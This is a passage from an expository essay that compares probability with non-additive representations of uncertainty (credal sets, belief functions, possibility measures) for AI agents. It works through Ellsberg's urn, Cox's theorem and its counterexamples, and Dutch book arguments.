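# Must an aligned AI's uncertainty be probabilistic? The case for probability and for non-additive alternatives

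## What does it mean for uncertainty to be probabilistic, and what are the alternatives?

Probabilism is the thesis that rational degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability theory. An agent that is 70% confident of rain must then be 30% confident of no rain, because its confidence in a claim and in the claim's negation must add up to 100%. Probability is by far the dominant model of partial belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists, statisticians and computer scientists have also built systems in which some confidence can go to neither a claim nor its negation. A system of numerical degrees of belief that breaks the adding-up rule is called a non-additive calculus. The main examples are belief functions, possibility measures, and the lower and upper bounds that come from sets of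 probabilities. Fuzzy logic is often listed with them, but it measures how true a vague statement is rather than how confident anyone is in it.

How uncertainty is represented matters for AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, and especially for aligned ones, which reliably do what people want. Such an agent is uncertain about the world, such as whether the file it is about to delete is the only copy. It is also uncertain about what people want. A user who asks for the cheapest flight may or may not accept a night on an airport floor, and the agent may have only one hastily typed sentence to go on. Designers have to choose a form for this uncertainty because a program can only store, combine and act on quantities of a definite kind. Their choice determines whether the program can distinguish having no idea from finding the possibilities evenly balanced. Walley (1996),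 in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, compared four candidates for the hand-built advisory programs of that period. He illustrated what can go wrong with MYCIN, which helped doctors diagnose blood infections using numbers called certainty factors. These were easy to collect and compute with, but they had no clear meaning, so nobody could justify the rules for combining them.

### The probability axioms

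Take a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which is the true one, and let an event be any set of outcomes. A probability measure P assigns each event a number under three conditions, usually credited to the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov:

- P(A) is never negative.
- The event containing every outcome has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both hold, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The last condition is additivity, which means that if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). (A stronger version covers infinite sequences of events, but nothing below depends on it.) Since exactly one of A and not-A is true, it follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). It also follows that a claim is never more probable than anything it entails.

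Additivity rules out being 0.9 confident of a claim and 0.9 confident of its negation, which hardly anyone objects to. It also rules out being 0.2 confident of each and leaving the other 0.6 uncommitted, and most of the dispute is about this second restriction. An agent that obeys the probability axioms has a precise credence, a degree of belief given by one number, in every event it considers.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician of the 1930s, defined your probability for A as the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket worth one euro if A happens and nothing otherwise. Walley points out that the substantive assumption here is that there is a single price. Someone might pay up to 20 cents for the ticket, refuse to sell it below 70, and do neither in between. He calls the requirement that the two prices be equal the Bayesian dogma of precision, and finds none of the arguments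 for it compelling. Without this requirement, each event has two numbers. Dubois, in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, describes them in general as a degree of certainty and a degree of plausibility, where A is plausible to the extent that not-A is not certain. The gap between them measures the agent's ignorance about A, and when the gap is zero for every event, the pair is an ordinary probability.

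### One urn, several descriptions

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The example goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg: Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, discussed situations in which many reasonable people make choices that fit no probabilities at all. (Which bets they prefer, and whether they are right to, is a matter for the discussion of exploitation.)

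The urn's 60 black and yellow balls could be divided in 61 ways, from no black balls to sixty. An agent with precise credences has to settle on one distribution over these possibilities, and symmetry between black and yellow suggests a probability of 1/3 for each colour. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that black and red then get the same probability because the expected number of black balls is 30, the same as the number of red ones. This is odd because the urn does contain 30 red balls, whereas 30 is only the average number of black balls over contents the agent cannot tell apart.

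Here the agent has no grounds for choosing one probability distribution. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. It is not clear whether Knight himself meant to abandon probability. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, suspects that he did not, and notes that Ellsberg criticised Knight for having probabilistic intuitions about this example.

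The most direct alternative is to keep all the distributions that fit the evidence. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, that together represent one state of belief. "Convex" means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members. For the urn, the set contains every distribution that gives 1/3 to red, b to black and 2/3 − b to yellow, with b anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Philosophers often picture a credal set as a committee whose members each have a complete set of precise credences. Convexity causes no problem for the urn, but it can in other cases. If every member thinks a bent coin is biased but they disagree about the direction, convexity requires the set to also include a member who thinks the coin is fair.

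The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while "black or yellow" has a lower and upper probability of 2/3. The lower probabilities of black and yellow therefore add up to less than the lower probability of "black or yellow", and their upper probabilities add up to 4/3, which is more than its upper probability. Imprecise probability is the family of theories that represent belief by credal sets or by these bounds.

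The interval [0, 2/3] is only a summary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that each distribution that raises the probability of black lowers that of yellow by the same amount, which the interval leaves out. For Walley, a lower probability is just the highest price at which the agent is willing to buy the ticket, and an upper probability is the lowest price at which it is willing to sell. He rejects, as a general account, the reading of these bounds as limits on an unknown correct probability, because for most questions no such number exists. That reading is natural for the urn because the urn has a true proportion of black balls.

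Belief functions, the basis of Dempster–Shafer theory, reach the same numbers for the urn by another route. The agent divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes, with none on the empty set. The mass m(S) is support for S as a whole that favours no particular outcome inside it. Two sums then give the degree of belief and the plausibility of an event A:

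Bel(A) = the sum of m(S) over every set S that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(S) over every set S that overlaps A

Walley suggests thinking of mass as a fluid that can move to any outcome in its set. Bel(A) is the fluid that cannot leave A, and Pl(A) is all the fluid that could end up there. For the urn, 1/3 of the mass goes on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}; *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) uses the same assignment, with white balls instead of black. No mass is assigned to {black} or {yellow} alone, so Bel(black) + Bel(yellow) = 0, while Bel(black or yellow) = 2/3. The plausibility of black is 2/3.

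The urn example uses the idea to keep track of unknown frequencies, which is roughly how the statistician Arthur Dempster introduced it in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer's later version represents evidence. Dubois illustrates it with a witness, John, who reports that a president is between 60 and 70 years old, but there is some chance p that John made this up. The range gets mass 1 − p. The remaining p goes to the set of all ages, because an invented report is no evidence that the president is younger than 60 or older than 70. Belief that the age lies outside the range is therefore 0, however large p is, whereas additivity would require it to be p.

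Possibility measures replace addition by taking the larger number. "A or B" is exactly as possible as the more possible of the two:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

The impossible event has possibility 0 and the sure event has possibility 1, so in a finite case at least one outcome must be fully possible. The dual measure is necessity, N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), so an event is necessary to the extent that its negation is not possible. Complete ignorance gives every outcome possibility 1. A fair coin therefore gets the same description as a coin about which one knows nothing, because one side must have possibility 1 and treating the sides alike gives the other possibility 1 too.

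The urn raises the same kind of problem. Its upper probabilities are 1/3 for red and 2/3 each for black and yellow. No possibility measure reproduces them, because it would have to give at least one color the value 1, so the agent has to loosen some of these bounds. Giving red, black and yellow the values 1/3, 1 and 1 keeps the upper bound on red but lowers the necessity of red to 0, which loses the information that at least a third of the balls are red. The values 1, 2/3 and 2/3 are just as legitimate, and they keep the lower bound on red but lose the upper one. The agent knows that the probability of red is both at most 1/3 and at least 1/3, but a possibility measure can record only one of these bounds.

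| Event | Equal split | Credal set (the same as Bel to Pl) | Necessity to possibility, values 1/3, 1, 1 | Necessity to possibility, values 1, 2/3, 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| black | 1/3 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 |
| red or black | 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory has a similar structure but grades disbelief in whole numbers. The grade for "A or B" is the lower of the grades for A and B.

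### How the calculi nest

These systems overlap a good deal, despite their separate vocabularies. If mass is assigned only to individual outcomes, Bel and Pl coincide and the belief function is an ordinary probability. If the sets that carry mass are nested, each inside the next, then Pl is a possibility measure and Bel is the corresponding necessity measure. John's testimony has this nested structure, because the range from 60 to 70 lies inside the set of all ages. The urn does not, because {red} and {black, yellow} have no outcome in common, which is why possibility theory could not preserve both bounds. Probabilities and possibility measures are therefore both special cases of belief functions, and they coincide only when the agent is certain of one outcome.

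Every belief function is also a lower probability. The probability distributions that give each event at least its degree of belief form a credal set, and the smallest probability this set gives to an event A is exactly Bel(A), while the largest is Pl(A). But some lower probabilities are not belief functions. For example, an agent might know only that no horse in a three-horse race has more than an even chance of winning. Each horse then has a lower probability of 0, and each pair has a lower probability of 1/2, since the third horse wins at most half the time. To match this with masses, each of the three pairs would need a mass of 1/2. These add up to 3/2, so the set of all three horses would need a mass of −1/2 for the total to be 1, and masses cannot be negative.

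A credal set can contain more information than its bounds on the probabilities of events. In Walley's football example, the user judges that the home team will probably not win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and of a loss between 0 and 1/3. But those bounds alone also allow a distribution with 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which contradicts the judgement that a win is more probable than a draw. Preserving that judgement requires keeping either the set itself or bounds on the expected values of bets as well as on the probabilities of events.

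If we consider only the numbers an agent holds at a given moment, it is nearly true that credal sets are the general theory and the others are special cases. But Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, argues against ranking the theories by generality and prefers to group them by their rationale. There is good reason for caution about such a ranking, because a theory of uncertainty also has rules for combining and revising its numbers. Dempster's rule for updating a belief function can give narrower intervals than updating the matching credal set one distribution at a time, so two agents can start from identical bounds, learn the same thing and reach different bounds.

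### Belief, truth and choice

Arguments about these calculi often run together three matters: how an agent's belief is represented, how truth is graded, and how decisions are made.

Fuzzy logic belongs to the second. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which assigns each object a number from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs to the set. If a person 178 cm tall belongs to the set of tall people to degree 0.6, then 0.6 is the degree of truth of "this person is tall". A vague statement can have such a degree even when nobody is unsure of anything. Suppose someone empties the urn and counts 37 black balls and 23 yellow ones. No uncertainty about the colours is left, but "there are far more black balls than yellow" is still neither plainly true nor plainly false. Spohn's example is Konstanz, a borderline case between a town and a city. More information about Konstanz would not settle which it is.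 He thinks it is a confusion to use a theory of vagueness to account for uncertainty.

The confusion goes back to the origins of possibility theory, which grew out of fuzzy sets. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy sets, proposed in 1978 that if all you learn about Sophia is that she is tall, the possibility that she is 178 cm tall should equal the degree to which 178 cm counts as tall. This derives a state of belief from the meaning of a word, and the results are not always welcome. For example, 190 cm and 210 cm are both clearly tall, so both come out as maximally possible. An AI agent can face vagueness and uncertainty at once. If a user asks for a "reasonably priced" hotel, the phrase is vague, and the agent is also uncertain where this user would draw the line. Whether degrees of truth are worth using for the vagueness is a separate question from how to represent the uncertainty.

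How an agent makes decisions is a separate question from how it represents uncertainty. With precise credences, the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected utilities. A ticket worth one dollar if the ball is black has an expected value anywhere from 0 to 67 cents, and the set alone does not determine what to pay for it. The maximin rule (Γ-maximin) is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Walley prefers a weaker rule, on which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. This can leave several options unbeaten, and he thinks any of them may then be reasonable. Two agents with the same beliefs about the urn can therefore behave differently,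 so an objection to cautious choices need not be an objection to the credal set.

The transferable belief model of Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes takes this separation further. An agent holds its beliefs as a belief function and converts them into a probability only when it has to bet. The conversion divides the mass on each set equally among the outcomes in that set. For the urn, the 2/3 on {black, yellow} becomes 1/3 on black and 1/3 on yellow, so the agent bets exactly as if it had split its confidence equally from the start.

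## Do the rules of consistent reasoning force an agent to use probabilities?

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that the rules of consistent reasoning very nearly force an agent to use probabilities. He asked what any graded notion of plausibility must be like to agree with ordinary logic, and derived the rules of probability using Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", without relying on bets or frequencies. He later expanded the argument in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (Cox, 1961). The physicist E. T. Jaynes built a philosophy of statistics on Cox's theorem, and the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called it the strongest argument for using standard probability. A strong form of the claim still circulates. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes probability as the "unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths". If that were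 right, using belief functions or possibility measures would be an error of reasoning.

### From "and" and "not" to the probability rules

Cox left several of his premises implicit. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, set them out one by one, and the derivation below follows his version. Write (A | X) for the plausibility of A given the information X. The premises are:

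- (A | X) is a single real number, higher for more plausible claims, and logically equivalent claims get the same number.
- (not A | X) depends only on (A | X), through some function S that never rises when (A | X) rises.
- (A and B | X) depends only on (A | B, X) and (B | X), through some function F that is continuous and strictly increasing in both.
- The numbers that can occur leave no gaps, in a sense that Halpern's counterexample will make clear.

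F takes the plausibility of A given B, and not just the plausibility of A, because the separate plausibilities of A and B do not determine the plausibility of "A and B". Suppose heads and tails are equally plausible, and let A be "heads". Then "A and B" is as plausible as heads if B is also "heads", but impossible if B is "tails", even though A and B have the same separate plausibilities in both cases. Van Horn uses similar arguments to eliminate five of nine candidate sets of inputs, but he admits that he has no completely compelling reason for picking the simplest of the remaining four.

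The product rule comes from the fact that it makes no difference how one brackets "A and B and C". Let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, let y be that of B given C, and let z be that of C. Someone who first combines B with C gets F(y, z), and then F(x, F(y, z)) for all three. Someone who first combines A with B, taking C as given, gets F(x, y), and then F(F(x, y), z). These are plausibilities of the same claim, so

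F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Mathematicians have known this associativity equation since the early nineteenth century. János Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing solution is addition in disguise: there is a rescaling g with g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. With w = e^g,

w(A and B | X) = w(A | B, X) × w(B | X),

which is the product rule of probability. It also follows that w is 1 for a certain claim and 0 for an impossible one.

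The product rule still holds if one raises every value of w to the same power, so there is a free choice left. Van Horn picks the power that gives 1/2 to a claim exactly as plausible as its negation. He then calculates the plausibility of "B but not A" in two ways. On the new scale, let B have the value y and "A and B" the value x. Then A given B has the value x/y, and "B but not A" has the value y·S(x/y). Alternatively, start from "not both A and B", which has the value S(x). It covers two cases, "not B" and "B but not A". The first has the value S(y), which is a fraction S(y)/S(x) of the whole, so the second has the value S(x)·S(S(y)/S(x)). Therefore

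y·S(x/y) = S(x)·S(S(y)/S(x)).

Negating a claim twice gives the claim back, so S(S(x)) = x as well. The only continuous, decreasing function that meets both conditions and maps 1/2 to itself is S(x) = 1 − x. So the values for A and not-A add to 1, and this and the product rule together imply additivity in general.

### A rescaling, not an identity

Cox's theorem establishes an isomorphism between an agent's degrees of belief and probabilities, meaning a one-to-one correspondence that preserves order and operations. Halpern stresses in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that Cox never claimed more than this. For example, an agent could store the square of each probability. For a fair die, it would give 0.25 to "even" and 0.25 to "odd", which add up to 0.5 instead of the 1 that additivity requires. But squares multiply just as probabilities do, and the square for a claim fixes the square for its negation,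 so this agent meets all of Cox's premises about "and" and "not". Taking square roots turns its numbers into ordinary probabilities.

Read literally, probabilism rules out this agent's degrees of belief, but Cox's theorem allows them. So degrees of belief that don't add up belong to a rival calculus only if no single rescaling would make them additive. The theorem also gives no reason to bet according to one scale rather than another. An agent that pays 25 cents for a one-dollar ticket on "even" behaves differently from one that pays 50, and the case against the first agent must come from elsewhere, such as the betting arguments in the next section.

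### Is one number enough?

Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, argue that the premise about negation settles in advance whether the agent must use probabilities, though it looks harmless because A and not-A are two sides of one question. If the number for A fixes the number for not-A, then one number describes the agent's uncertainty about both, and it cannot distinguish a claim that is certain from one that is merely possible. Belief functions, possibility measures, and lower and upper probabilities exist to make that distinction. Dubois and Prade find it unsurprising that a framework that excludes it leads to probability.

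In Ellsberg's urn, for example, the degree of belief in "black" is 0, and the degree of belief in "not black" is 1/3, because a third of the balls are known to be red. The urn contains no green balls, so the degree of belief in "green" is also 0, but the degree of belief in "not green" is 1. The function S would have to map 0 to both 1/3 and 1. Rescaling the degrees of belief can't help, because it would give both zeros the same new value.

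Van Horn defended the premise in a 1999 mailing-list exchange. He argued that exactly one of A and not-A is true, so evidence for A is always evidence against not-A, and that raising one's belief in A without lowering one's belief in not-A would allow that both might be true. A reply in the thread *Re: About Cox approach* gave a counterexample. Someone has a belief of 0.95 that a patient does not have lung cancer and a belief of 0.000001 that the patient does, and leaves the rest uncommitted. When the patient coughs, the belief in cancer rises to 0.00001 and the uncommitted part shrinks by the same amount. The belief in "no cancer" stays at 0.95, but its plausibility falls from 0.999999 to 0.99999, so the cough still counts against "no cancer". Van Horn's argument shows that something about not-A must go down, but in a theory with two numbers, that can be the upper one (plausibility) rather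 than the lower one (belief).

Van Horn is more cautious in the 2003 paper. He grants that the use of a single real number is probably the most basic difference between Bayesians and their opponents, and that the negation premise depends on it. His remaining argument is the practical one that a single number is simpler and permits the familiar rule of maximising expected utility. That is a fair reason for an engineer to try probability first, but it does not show that anyone who uses two numbers reasons inconsistently.

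A single number also makes every pair of claims comparable. An agent must find rain tomorrow more plausible than a stock-market fall next year, or less plausible, or exactly as plausible. Halpern calls this a strong assumption, and he points out that even Jaynes admitted that plausibilities without a complete ranking may be a reasonable alternative. (The philosopher John Norton charges all proofs of this kind with circularity, a charge that comes up again with the accuracy arguments.)

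The word "strictly" adds an assumption to the premise about "and". Take an agent with three grades: 1 for what its information implies, 0 for what its information excludes, and 1/2 for everything else. Its grade for not-A is 1 minus its grade for A. Its grade for "A and B" is the smaller of its grades for A given B and for B. These grades meet all of Cox's requirements for negation, and taking the minimum is continuous and associative. But no rescaling turns them into probabilities. For two unrelated coins, the agent gives 1/2 to the first landing heads, 1/2 to the second, and 1/2 to both, so the number replacing 1/2 would have to equal its own square, and only 0 and 1 do.

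Dubois and Prade cite the minimum as a perfectly good way of combining plausibilities that Cox's smoothness conditions exclude for purely technical reasons. The requirement that F be strictly increasing also excludes the minimum, and that requirement is easier to justify. If B becomes more plausible while A given B remains possible and equally plausible, most people would expect "A and B" to become more plausible. Van Horn admits that some disagree, but the theorem needs the requirement.

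### Halpern's twelve outcomes

An agent can assign one number to each claim, accept the premises about "not" and "and" in their strict form, and still avoid having to use probabilities if it has only finitely many events to consider. Halpern (2011) constructs such an agent with twelve possible outcomes in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*.

The outcomes come in four groups of three, and each outcome has a weight. As in probability theory, the agent's belief in an event is the event's share of the total weight of the outcomes that remain possible. The one exception is that whenever all three outcomes of the fourth group remain possible, the agent moves a small weight δ from the first of them to the second.

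If a group has weights a, b and c, the belief in its first outcome given the first two is a/(a + b), and the belief in the first two given all three is (a + b)/(a + b + c). F has to combine these into the belief in the first outcome given all three. Each group therefore fixes one value of F:

| Group | Relative weights | Value of F |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| second | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
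| third | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| fourth | 3, 2, 14, with the shift of δ | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

(Halpern multiplies the weights of the last three groups by 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁸, which does not affect the ratios within a group.) When x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19, combining y and z first gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, while combining x and y first gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. So F is not associative, and no rescaling will produce the product rule. Yet S(x) is 1 − x, and Halpern proves that F can be made as smooth as desired and strictly increasing wherever its inputs are above 0.

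The proof has a gap because the bracketing argument shows that F is associative only for values of x, y and z that occur together in one chain of nested events. In Halpern's example, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 all occur, but never in the same chain, so the two calculations need not agree.

The agent in Halpern's example has beliefs that add up given any fixed information, but learning something new can change them in an odd way. If it knows that the truth lies in the fourth group, it weighs the first two outcomes as 3 − δ to 2 + δ. If it then learns that the third outcome is false, it weighs them as 3 to 2, although the news had no bearing on which of the two was true. The example exposes a gap in an argument for probability, but it does not support belief functions or possibility measures. Halpern says he is not suggesting that anyone abandon probability, and he conjectures that every function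 meeting Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to one that can be rescaled into a probability.

The mathematician Jeff Paris had already found the missing assumption, which is called density. Under this assumption, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there are four events, each inside the one before, whose successive conditional plausibilities come as close to those numbers as you like. Because F is continuous, density makes F associative everywhere, but it also requires infinitely many events. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, object that a theorem with this premise does not apply even to a pair of dice, and *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) raises the same objection about a single coin toss.

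Van Horn replies that Halpern holds the agent's background information fixed, and that if this information can vary, a single proposition can take any number of plausibility values. For example, the plausibility that a certain atom will decay within the hour depends on the isotope's half-life, which could have any of a continuum of values before anyone has measured it. He adds that rules of reasoning that hold in only one domain would be of little use. Halpern had himself described two similar repairs. One adds enough irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, to make the domain infinite. The other requires the same F and S in every domain, each of which may be finite. Halpern finds the second more reasonable, though he notes that both still exclude an agent with only finitely many grades of belief. Terenin and Draper replace density with the requirement that the calculus still work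 when one considers the same experiment twice.

An agent with a fixed list of propositions and fixed information does not satisfy density, so the theorem, taken literally, does not cover it. But a designer has to choose F and S before knowing what the agent will be told. A rule for combining plausibilities would be a poor choice if it was sound for twelve particular outcomes but broke down when someone added a coin toss. Density has received more attention than any other premise, but it is probably the least troublesome for a defender of probability.

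### Van Horn's uniqueness theorem

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, later gave a different proof that avoids most of these disputes. He no longer assumes that plausibilities are numbers, or even that any two of them are comparable. There is no function S, no function F and no density assumption. He instead asks that plausibility keep four properties of classical propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not":

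- Swapping the premise or the claim for a logically equivalent one changes nothing. (For the claim, equivalence given the premise is enough.)
- Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes nothing.
- Adding a consistent premise about an unrelated subject changes nothing.
- If A implies B given the premise, but B does not imply A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

The proof works by counting combinations, each of which assigns true or false to every basic statement. Let n be the number of combinations that fit the premise, and let m be the number of those in which the claim is true. By the first two properties, one can rename the combinations freely, so the claim's plausibility can depend only on m and n. By the third, one can add an unrelated question with k possible answers, which multiplies both m and n by k, so the plausibility can depend only on the ratio m/n. By the fourth,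 a higher ratio means a strictly higher plausibility. Plausibilities therefore correspond one to one with the fractions from 0 to 1, and the matching probability is m/n.

This is stronger than Cox's result because it supplies the probabilities themselves, which can be strange. Suppose all an agent knows is that if a file is the only copy, then the backup has failed. This excludes one of the four combinations, "only copy, backup working", and leaves three equally likely ones. The file is the only copy in one of those three, so learning the conditional lowers the probability that it is the only copy from 1/2 to 1/3.

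Van Horn would reply that an agent which knows more about files and backups should include that knowledge in the premise, and that uneven probabilities arise from counting finer possibilities. He illustrates this with an old puzzle about three boxes with two drawers each. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins and one holds one of each. You open a drawer in one of the boxes and find gold. The chance that its other drawer also holds gold is 2/3. You get this answer by counting the possible contents of all three boxes, which gives six cases, four of them with gold in the other drawer. If you consider only the box you opened, there seem to be just two cases, which would make the chance 1/2.

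The drawback is that everything the agent knows has to fit into a propositional formula. Van Horn asks whether "soft" information, such as a mere tendency of two things to go together, can always be put in that form, and leaves the question open. A forum post, *Has Van Horn fixed Cox's theorem*, raises the same concern that this requirement may be too restrictive.

The objection from Dubois and Prade no longer applies directly, since a pair of numbers could serve as a plausibility here, but the fourth property excludes such pairs. Van Horn shows this, in effect, with the three grades from earlier (implied, excluded, neither), which have the first three properties and lack the fourth. Those grades are the same as a belief function for complete ignorance. Belief and plausibility are both 1 for what the premise implies, both 0 for what it excludes, and 0 and 1 respectively for everything else.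 If an agent knows only that a ball is red, black or yellow, Van Horn requires it to find "black or yellow" strictly more plausible than "black", because a yellow ball is possible and would make only the first true. A defender of belief functions can reply that the agent is entitled only to "at least as plausible", since the urn may contain no yellow balls. That seems a respectable answer, but it is harder to defend than the objection to Cox's negation premise, because it means rejecting a good intuition.

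### Which logic?

Both theorems extend classical logic, in which every claim is either true or false. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), the philosopher Mark Colyvan concluded that Cox's theorem does not support the thesis that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty, because it presupposes the law of excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" always holds. Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, lacks this law. It allows one to assert "A or not A" only with a proof of one side or the other. Not-not-A is then weaker than A, so S(S(x)) need not equal x, and the derivation of the sum rule fails at that step. Some philosophers accept this and define probability over intuitionistic logic, where belief in A and belief in not-A can add up to less than 1.

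Colyvan's point limits what the theorem establishes, but it gives little support to most of the rival calculi. Belief functions and possibility measures are defined over ordinary events, for which excluded middle holds. A drawn ball is either black or not, however little anyone knows about the urn. The objection has more force for vague statements such as "Jim is tall", which Van Horn deliberately sets aside. Such statements come up again in the discussion of degrees of truth.

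### What each rival has to reject

Cox's theorem, with Paris's repair, shows that anyone who accepts all its premises is using probabilities, perhaps on an unusual scale. A theory whose numbers cannot be rescaled to be additive must therefore reject at least one of those premises.

| Theory | Premise it rejects | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief functions | The number for A fixes the number for not-A | "Black" and "green" both get 0, but their negations get 1/3 and 1 |
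| Credal sets | Each claim has a single number | "Black" has every value from 0 to 2/3 |
| Possibility measures | The number for A fixes the number for not-A | "Heads" and a sure event both get 1, but their negations get 1 and 0 |
| Ranking theory | The number for A fixes the number for not-A | If disbelief in A is 0, disbelief in not-A may be 0 or any higher grade |
| Fuzzy logic | Every claim is either true or false | "This person is tall" is true to degree 0.6 |

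Of the alternatives to a single probability distribution, credal sets depart least from Cox's requirements. Every distribution in the set obeys the probability rules, and the only requirement dropped is that there be just one distribution. Paul Snow, a researcher, complained that Cox's followers had misread Cox as making single-distribution models obligatory. Van Horn replied on the same mailing list that Cox's own opinion didn't matter and that the argument had to stand on its merits. But the argument assumes at its first step that plausibility is a single number, and the main reason it gives is convenience.

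## Can an agent be exploited if its beliefs do not add up?

Cox's theorem allows an agent that stores the square of each probability, and so gives 0.25 to "even" and 0.25 to "odd" on the roll of a fair die. Suppose the agent treats each number as a price in dollars, at which it will either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the outcome occurs. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for 50 cents in total. One of the two has to pay, so the agent loses 50 cents however the die lands. A Dutch book is a package of bets like this one, which guarantees one side a loss. De Finetti used the threat of Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities.

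### The Dutch book theorem

An agent that gives 0.2 to A and 0.2 to not-A will sell both tickets for a total of 40 cents. It must then pay out $1, so it loses 60 cents whether or not A is true. If it gave 0.7 to each, it would buy both tickets for $1.40 and get back only $1. The agent avoids a sure loss on the pair only if its two prices add up to $1.

Other failures of additivity are just as easy to exploit. The belief function for Ellsberg's urn gives 0 to black, 0 to yellow and 2/3 to "black or yellow". An agent that bought and sold at these prices would pay 67 cents for a $1 ticket on "black or yellow" and give away a $1 ticket on black and another on yellow. If the ball is red, no ticket pays. If it is black or yellow, the agent collects a dollar and pays one out. Either way, the agent loses 67 cents, although each trade looked fair by its own prices.

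De Finetti's theorem is that a list of prices is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability measure makes every price equal to its ticket's expected payoff. Under such a measure, each trade has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite package of trades. A package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such package exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this half of the theorem, that such prices are safe, to John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman, who published separate proofs in 1955.

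It is harder to get from prices to beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it. The philosopher Alan Hájek added that prices which allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain, since the bookmaker could make the same trades the other way round. (His repair is to let agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Agents with additive prices can then make sure gains too, and only the sure losses are peculiar to the others.)

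An agent can be open to a sure loss without reasoning badly. Suppose it must quote a price for a bet that pays $1 if the millionth digit of π is even, and it has no time to work out the digit. The answer is mathematically necessary, so any price strictly between $0 and $1 allows a sure loss. Yet 50 cents reflects what the agent knows far better than a blind guess of $0 or $1.

Frank Ramsey, who had the idea first, and de Finetti both saw the underlying fault as a kind of inconsistency, which seems the better reading. A ticket on A and a ticket on not-A together are certain to pay a dollar, and the agent values the pair at 40 cents. But on this reading the argument assumes that the agent values the pair at no more than the sum of the two tickets' separate values. An agent might sell either ticket alone for 20 cents but refuse to sell both for less than a dollar, because it notices that exactly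 one of them will pay.

### Different prices for buying and selling

Walley replies that an agent's buying and selling prices for a ticket need not be the same. Suppose the agent will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket on A, and at most 20 cents for one on not-A. Selling an A ticket for 80 cents is then equivalent to buying a not-A ticket for 20 cents, since either trade gains the agent 80 cents if A is false and loses it 20 cents if A is true. So the agent buys either ticket at 20 cents or less, sells at 80 cents or more, and does neither in between. A bookmaker must pay $1.60 to buy both tickets from the agent, and receives 40 cents for selling it both. Exactly one of the tickets pays $1, so the agent gains 60 cents either way.

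This does not mean that anything goes. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023), in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, set out the two conditions that Walley placed on buying prices:

- **Avoiding sure loss.** No package of purchases at the stated prices, in any amounts, loses money in every outcome. An agent that would pay 60 cents for A and 60 cents for not-A fails this.
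- **Coherence.** In addition, no stated price is lower than a price to which the agent's other prices already commit it.

Suppose an agent would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on red and up to 10 cents for one on black, but says it would pay at most 35 cents for one on "red or black". Nobody can exploit it, because it won't sell a "red or black" ticket at 35 cents. But it would buy the red and black tickets for a total of 40 cents, and together they are equivalent to a "red or black" ticket. Its stated limit is therefore 5 cents lower than its other two limits imply.

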